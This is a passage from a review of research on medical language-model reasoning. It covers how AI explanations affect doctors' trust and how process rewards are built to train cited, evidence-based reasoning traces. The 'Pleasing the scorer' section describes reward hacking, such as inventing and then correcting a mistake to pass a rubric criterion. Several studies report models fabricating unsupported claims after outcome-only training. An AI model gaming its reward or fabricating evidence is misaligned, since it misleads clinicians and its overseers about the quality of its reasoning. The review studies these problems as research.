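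When the list did not contain the right disease, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not help. The odds ratio for this outcome was 46 after the list and 54 after the reasoning, but the intervals were very wide, from about 6 to nearly 6,000 and from about 7 to nearly 7,000. These ratios don't show how many doctors the model misled, because they combine answers that got worse with answers that didn't change, and few answers would improve after a list that lacks the right disease. Every doctor also saw the list before the reasoning, so the experiment can't show how the reasoning would have affected a doctor who was still undecided.

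*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomized experiment in radiology, was more favourable to reasoning. It collected 2,020 assessments of cases with images from doctors who received no help, a diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (interval −1.8 to 11.8) and the list by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0), so neither gain is clearly different from zero. According to the trade publication summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning produced the highest accuracy and helped the doctors judge when to rely on the advice. The list made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

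The two experiments may differ because the radiologists could compare each step with the image. People who can't check the reasoning seem to fare worse. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made the public more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

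Earlier experiments also suggest that explanations don't reliably protect doctors from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Citations may have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors assessing skin cases relied more on advice when its sources appeared to support it, even when the advice was wrong. That result is observational and based on few wrong recommendations.

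*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested reasoning traces directly, though not with doctors. Participants had to accept or reject a model's answers without being able to check them. Both reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only a dual explanation, which presents both sides, made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

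## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Rewarding only the final answer leaves the medical content of the reasoning trace unchecked. Rewards for calibrated confidence or for agreement between the trace and the answer do not check it either. Several groups have therefore added a process reward that scores this content. Their models' reasoning then receives better ratings, and accuracy holds steady or rises by a few points. However, the ratings mostly measure how well the reasoning is supported, not whether it produced the answer.

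### Checking each claim against its source

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7B model that alternates between short passages of reasoning and searches of clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and abstracts of medical papers. The model then writes an evidence summary, in which every claim should cite a numbered search result, and gives its answer.

In one printed example, the model must choose the first treatment for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had a heart attack two years ago. After outcome-only training, it searches once and correctly chooses metformin with empagliflozin. But two of the three claims in its summary have no citation, and one of those, that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial, is wrong. The drug reduced those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. A doctor who trusted the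 summary would overestimate the drug's benefit, yet the output earns the full accuracy reward.

MedAgent-R1's reward makes credit for the answer conditional on the evidence:

$$R=r_{\mathrm{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_{\mathrm{faith}}>0]+0.2\,r_{\mathrm{valid}}+0.5\,r_{\mathrm{faith}}+0.1\,r_{\mathrm{concise}}$$

The training program computes it as follows:

1. A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another estimates the probability that a cited passage supports each claim. A claim without a citation scores 0.
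2. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\mathrm{faith}}$ is the average score. If even one claim falls short, $r_{\mathrm{faith}}$ is −0.5.
3. A right answer earns 1 point ($r_{\mathrm{acc}}$), but only if $r_{\mathrm{faith}}$ is positive. Chen and colleagues call this condition a gate.
4. The share of searches that found relevant passages is $r_{\mathrm{valid}}$. The last term, $r_{\mathrm{concise}}$, is minus the number of searches divided by eight, and never goes below −1.

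Suppose a model gives four outputs for a patient with an aortic dissection. The model makes two relevant searches in each output, so the second and fourth terms add 0.2 − 0.025 = 0.175 to every total. In outputs where all the claims have support, the claims' average score is 0.85.

| Diagnosis | Claims | Accuracy after the gate | Evidence term | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | all supported | 1 | 0.425 | 1.60 | +1.59 |
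| Wrong | all supported | 0 | 0.425 | 0.60 | +0.13 |
| Right | one unsupported | 0 | −0.25 | −0.075 | −0.86 |
| Wrong | one unsupported | 0 | −0.25 | −0.075 | −0.86 |

With the gate, a right diagnosis with a single unsupported claim scores no higher than a wrong one, and lower than a wrong one with good citations. Without the gate, it would earn 0.925, which is more than the 0.60 for a wrong diagnosis with good citations but less than the 1.60 for a right diagnosis with good citations. The gated ranking suits a doctor who checks every claim, but not one who reads only the diagnosis.

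### Better answers with less use of evidence

Chen and colleagues started from one model, supervised fine-tuned (SFT) on well-cited examples, and trained it with GRPO using either an outcome-only reward or the full reward. All figures except the safety scores are averages over three runs.

| Measure | SFT | SFT, then outcome-only | SFT, then full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four sets of medical questions | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
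| Fabricated claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Match with physicians' key claims (F1) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Safety of advice to patients (0–100) | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by five points, but the share of claims counted as fabricated nearly doubled, to 31.8%. That count includes true claims that lack a citation, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly a third of the claims were false.

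The full reward reversed the decline without reducing accuracy. The model also missed fewer of the points that physicians considered essential (third row), which suggests that it did not avoid penalties simply by making fewer claims. The gate contributed a good deal. Without it, 12.8% of claims were fabricated, and without any reward for evidence, 28.5% were. A 14B model showed the same pattern, fabricating 15.2% of claims after SFT, 30.5% after outcome-only training and 4.3% with the full reward.

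The safety scores come from 1,000 patient consultations in OpenAI's HealthBench test. The full model scored 13.2 points higher than the outcome-only model, with an interval of 10.5 to 15.9. GPT-5.5 graded the written advice, so the scores reflect another model's assessment of safety and may partly reflect a bias toward citations.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models used their search results, by replacing them on 800 questions with results for unrelated questions. The outcome-only model still answered 69.4% correctly, while the full model fell to 58.5%. The paper reports drops of 5.2 and 16.6 points, but these are approximate because the baselines are accuracy on the complete test sets, not on the same 800 questions. The outcome-only model had evidently been answering largely from memory.

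Relying on evidence also has a drawback. When the searches returned nothing, the outcome-only model scored 67.8% and the full model 54.6%. The full model gives better citations, but a hospital with an unreliable search tool would get worse answers from it than from the outcome-only model.

### Scoring each step by a clinical rubric

MedAgent-R1's evidence score covers the finished summary, so it can't reward a good search whose results the model later misreads. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores every step separately, where a step is one passage of reasoning followed by a search or an answer. Its models also search medical texts and have 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

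The criteria follow five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians on 26 initial yes-or-no criteria. They merged overlapping criteria and dropped those that nearly all traces met or nearly all failed. A medical expert then edited the remaining 15.

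One appraisal criterion is whether a cited passage supports the claim attached to it. In one printed example, a patient has movement problems, psychiatric symptoms and rings around the corneas, and the question is which metal has built up in the body. The model without this training cites a list of diseases that resemble Wilson disease and concludes that the metal is lead. The trained model cites a passage linking the rings to copper, which is the correct answer, and explains why lists of similar diseases are less useful.

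During training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judges each step on the criteria that apply to it. A first step gets a score for its question and a search for its aim, while a step that follows search results gets one for how it interprets them. The program compares each step with others that the model took at a similar point, which yields a process advantage $A^P$. It adds this to the usual advantage for the final answer, $A^O$:

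$$A=A^O+0.05\,A^P$$

The process term has a small weight. If the answer is right and $A^O$ is +1, a careless step with $A^P=-2$ still gets +0.9. FaithMed therefore reinforces poor reasoning that precedes a right answer only slightly less than it would without the process term. It matters most when all eight sampled answers are right or all are wrong, because $A^O$ is then zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with a process reward for the whole output, which gives every step the same feedback. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical tests.

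| Model | Outcome-only | Plus whole-output process reward | Plus step-level process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, no SFT | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| 1.7B, after SFT | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| 4B, no SFT | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| 4B, after SFT | 57.4 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

The whole-output reward made almost no difference in three rows and lowered accuracy in the other. The step-level reward raised accuracy in all four, but by only 1.1 and 2.1 points after SFT. The 5.8-point gain reported in the abstract is the average for the two models without SFT. The results don't support the 10.8 points given in the introduction. For the 4B model without SFT, more than half of the gain came from one test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, it rose from 71.3% to 74.8%.

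### Matching the trace to a reference argument

A process reward can also compare the trace with an argument known to reach the right diagnosis. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, represent that argument as a graph of the key evidence. They built each graph in stages:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote an explanation that ended in the correct answer.
2. Three other models broke it into statements that each link two concepts, such as "biopsy confirms invasive ductal carcinoma". The researchers kept the statements that at least two models extracted.
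3. A program started at the correct answer and worked backwards, keeping only the statements that lead to it.
4. The program removed shortcuts. If A leads to B and B leads to C, it deleted any direct link from A to C.

During GRPO, the model GPT-OSS-120B extracts the same kind of statements from each trace. The reasoning score and the total reward are

$$R_{\mathrm{reason}}=0.5\,R_{\mathrm{node}}+0.3\,R_{\mathrm{struct}}+0.2\,R_{\mathrm{chain}}$$

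$$R=0.3\,R_{\mathrm{reason}}+0.6\,R_{\mathrm{answer}}+0.1\,R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

The first part of the reasoning score, $R_{\mathrm{node}}$, measures how closely the trace's concepts match those in the graph. $R_{\mathrm{struct}}$ is the share of the graph's statements that appear in the trace, and $R_{\mathrm{chain}}$ is the share that forms the largest connected piece.

Suppose that the graph for the dissection case is a chain of five concepts joined by four statements, and a trace includes all five concepts but omits the third statement. Its reasoning score is 0.825, made up of 0.5 for the concepts, 0.225 for the three statements it includes, and 0.1 for the largest connected piece, which has two statements. With the right diagnosis and format, the total reward is 0.95. A right diagnosis with a reasoning score of zero earns 0.70, and a wrong diagnosis with perfect reasoning earns 0.40.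 MedCEG therefore rewards a right diagnosis more than a wrong one regardless of the reasoning, whereas MedAgent-R1 does not always do so.

Mu and colleagues trained an 8B model this way. On MedCase, which asks for a diagnosis from a published case report without listing options, accuracy rose from 16.8% before training to 28.7% after SFT and 31.6% after GRPO. On MedQA, it rose from 61.6% to 72.0% and then 75.4%. Most of the improvement on both tests came from SFT. GRPO without the reasoning score was only marginally better than SFT, and performance collapsed when the model was rewarded for matching the larger, unpruned graph. Mu and colleagues suspect that too much prescribed detail kept the model from exploring.

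AlphaMed-8B, which another group trained with an outcome-only reward, had the same MedQA score as MedCEG, 75.4%. But judges rated its reasoning well below MedCEG's, with 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence. In a published example about a skin disease that appears after contact with water, the diagnosis appears in the third of AlphaMed-8B's nine steps, before any discussion of the biopsy or the alternatives. The expert reviewer gave this reasoning zero for logic. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

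Using a graph of one argument also penalises sound alternatives, since doctors can often reach a diagnosis by more than one route. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) use a simpler method with the same problem in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*. They trained a 3B model on medical images and rewarded traces whose sentences resembled those of a reference trace, in the same order.

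Their experiment added the rewards one at a time. Average accuracy on six sets of image questions was 0.598 after SFT and 0.594 after GRPO with a reward only for the tags. Adding a reward for the right answer raised it to 0.659, and adding the similarity reward raised it to 0.689. The SFT examples already had the tags, so the tag-only result is good evidence that rewarding tags alone doesn't improve average accuracy in a model that knows the format. The reference traces are less reassuring because, although two vision models wrote them, the model that checked them, DeepSeek-R1, can't see images.

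### Rewarding the form of clinical reasoning

Some process rewards don't depend on whether the medical reasoning is correct. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B model to divide its trace into an intuitive part and an analytical part, followed by a conclusion. The model earns 1 point for following this structure and another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and up to 0.5 for avoiding irrelevant text, such as words in another language. A false analysis can therefore earn all of the points for reasoning if it follows the right layout.

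Accuracy was nevertheless higher than with plain GRPO.

| Test | GRPO | Clinical-R1 reward | SFT, then GRPO | SFT, then Clinical-R1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.4 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| MedMCQA | 49.9 | 55.1 | 48.9 | 58.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 12.6 | 14.9 | 12.6 | 16.1 |

The models trained only on MedQA, so the larger gain on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance examination questions, is encouraging. The cause is less clear, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the reward for the required structure once every output has it. The prompt's instructions to consider a case in two ways may have helped more than the reward did.

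Without SFT, both GRPO and training with the Clinical-R1 reward increased the number of unsupported or invented claims, though the increase was smaller with the Clinical-R1 reward. On MedQA, judges counted an average of 0.69 such claims per output in the untrained model, 1.21 after GRPO and 1.06 with the Clinical-R1 reward.

### How long flawed examples last

Most of these systems learn from example traces before reinforcement learning, and the examples often contain mistakes. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much such mistakes matter, using school mathematics and a 1B model. They inserted six kinds of error, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, into correct solutions and carried each error through to the end. They varied the kind and position of the error, the share of damaged examples, and whether the trace, the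 final answer or both were wrong. This produced 360 damaged training sets, which they used alongside one clean set.

After SFT alone, the share of problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean examples to 13.8% when every example was damaged. GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of damage, and the model trained on the worst set finished only 1.8 points below the one trained on clean examples. Without SFT, GRPO reached 35.0%.

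The examples seem to have taught the model mainly the layout. After GRPO, it reached 69.3% with eight three-line traces containing nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, compared with 60.9% with eight traces containing correct sums and 60.7% with the full set of correct solutions. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach arithmetic better than correct ones, so the gap suggests that single runs vary by several points.

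This recovery is in answer accuracy and may not extend to diagnostic reasoning. A wrong operation in a mathematics problem usually produces a wrong answer, so the accuracy reward discourages it, but a false statement about a patient may leave the diagnosis unchanged. Example traces in the hospital billing study often misstated facts, and a printed trace still contained such an error after GRPO.

MedAgent-R1 is the opposite case, and its results fit the same explanation. Its SFT examples cited their sources properly, but the model could answer examination questions from memory, and outcome-only training weakened its habit of citing sources.

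### Pleasing the scorer

A model may learn to raise its score without reasoning well. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural judges because of this kind of reward hacking. One of FaithMed's criteria carries this risk because it requires the trace to name a tempting diagnosis, find evidence against it and switch to a better one. A model can pass by inventing a mistake and correcting it, but fails if it is right from the start.

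The most useful safeguard is to test the reasoning with a judge that was not used in training, and to have people check that judge. The studies differ a lot in how thoroughly they did this.

| System | Scorer in training | Judges of the reasoning in testing | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgent-R1 | small text-comparison model | GPT-5.5, then Gemini 3.1 Pro | physicians reviewed 300 claims and 200 questions |
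| FaithMed | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with 15 criteria | the same criteria, with no other judge named | clinicians annotated selected cases |
| MedCEG | GPT-OSS-120B and the evidence graphs | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and a third model | experts scored 500 outputs |
| Clinical-R1 | fixed rules | Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5 | none |

MedAgent-R1 has the strongest evidence. With Gemini as the judge, the fabrication rates were 32.5% for the outcome-only model and 5.2% for the full model, close to GPT-5.5's figures. Two physicians also found a large gap, but their sample deliberately included extra fabricated claims, so it can't confirm the exact rates. Chen and colleagues also checked for gaming. The full model's sentences contained slightly more specific medical terms than the outcome-only model's, so it had not become vaguer, and it still rephrased its sources instead of copying them. But when they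 doubled the weight of the evidence term, the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about one point. The objection therefore applies here too, and the weighting of the reward terms matters.

FaithMed's average score on its own criteria was about 15 points higher than that of the same models with search but no training. This mainly shows that the models learned what they were rewarded for. FaithMed's higher accuracy is better evidence of improvement, because the judge's preferences don't affect whether an answer matches the key.

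MedCEG's judges were only partly independent. One of them, Qwen3-235B, had helped build the graphs. The paper names the third judge as GPT-5 in one place and Gemini-2.5-Pro in another, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the reference explanations. Experts' scores were within half a point of the judges' average score 73.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, which scored the traces in training, also marked the final answers on MedCase.

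### Support and faithfulness

All four papers use "faithful" or "faithfulness", but mostly not to mean that the trace reflects what produced the answer. In MedCEG's tests, it means that the reasoning keeps to the facts of the case. Gu and colleagues measure it by counting the correct and relevant medical claims in an output, so a longer trace can score higher. FaithMed's criteria concern how well the model seeks and uses evidence.

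Chen and colleagues draw this distinction and state that their reward can enforce only support by evidence. Their experiment with replaced search results goes further than the other studies by showing that the full model's answers depend on what it retrieves, but it doesn't show that the answers depend on what the model writes. The model could reach a diagnosis while reading the search results and write a well-cited summary afterwards.

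Editing the written summary before the model answers would test whether the answer depends on it. A reward could also target this dependence directly, as Yu and colleagues' reward did on puzzles, but none of these four medical systems includes such a reward.
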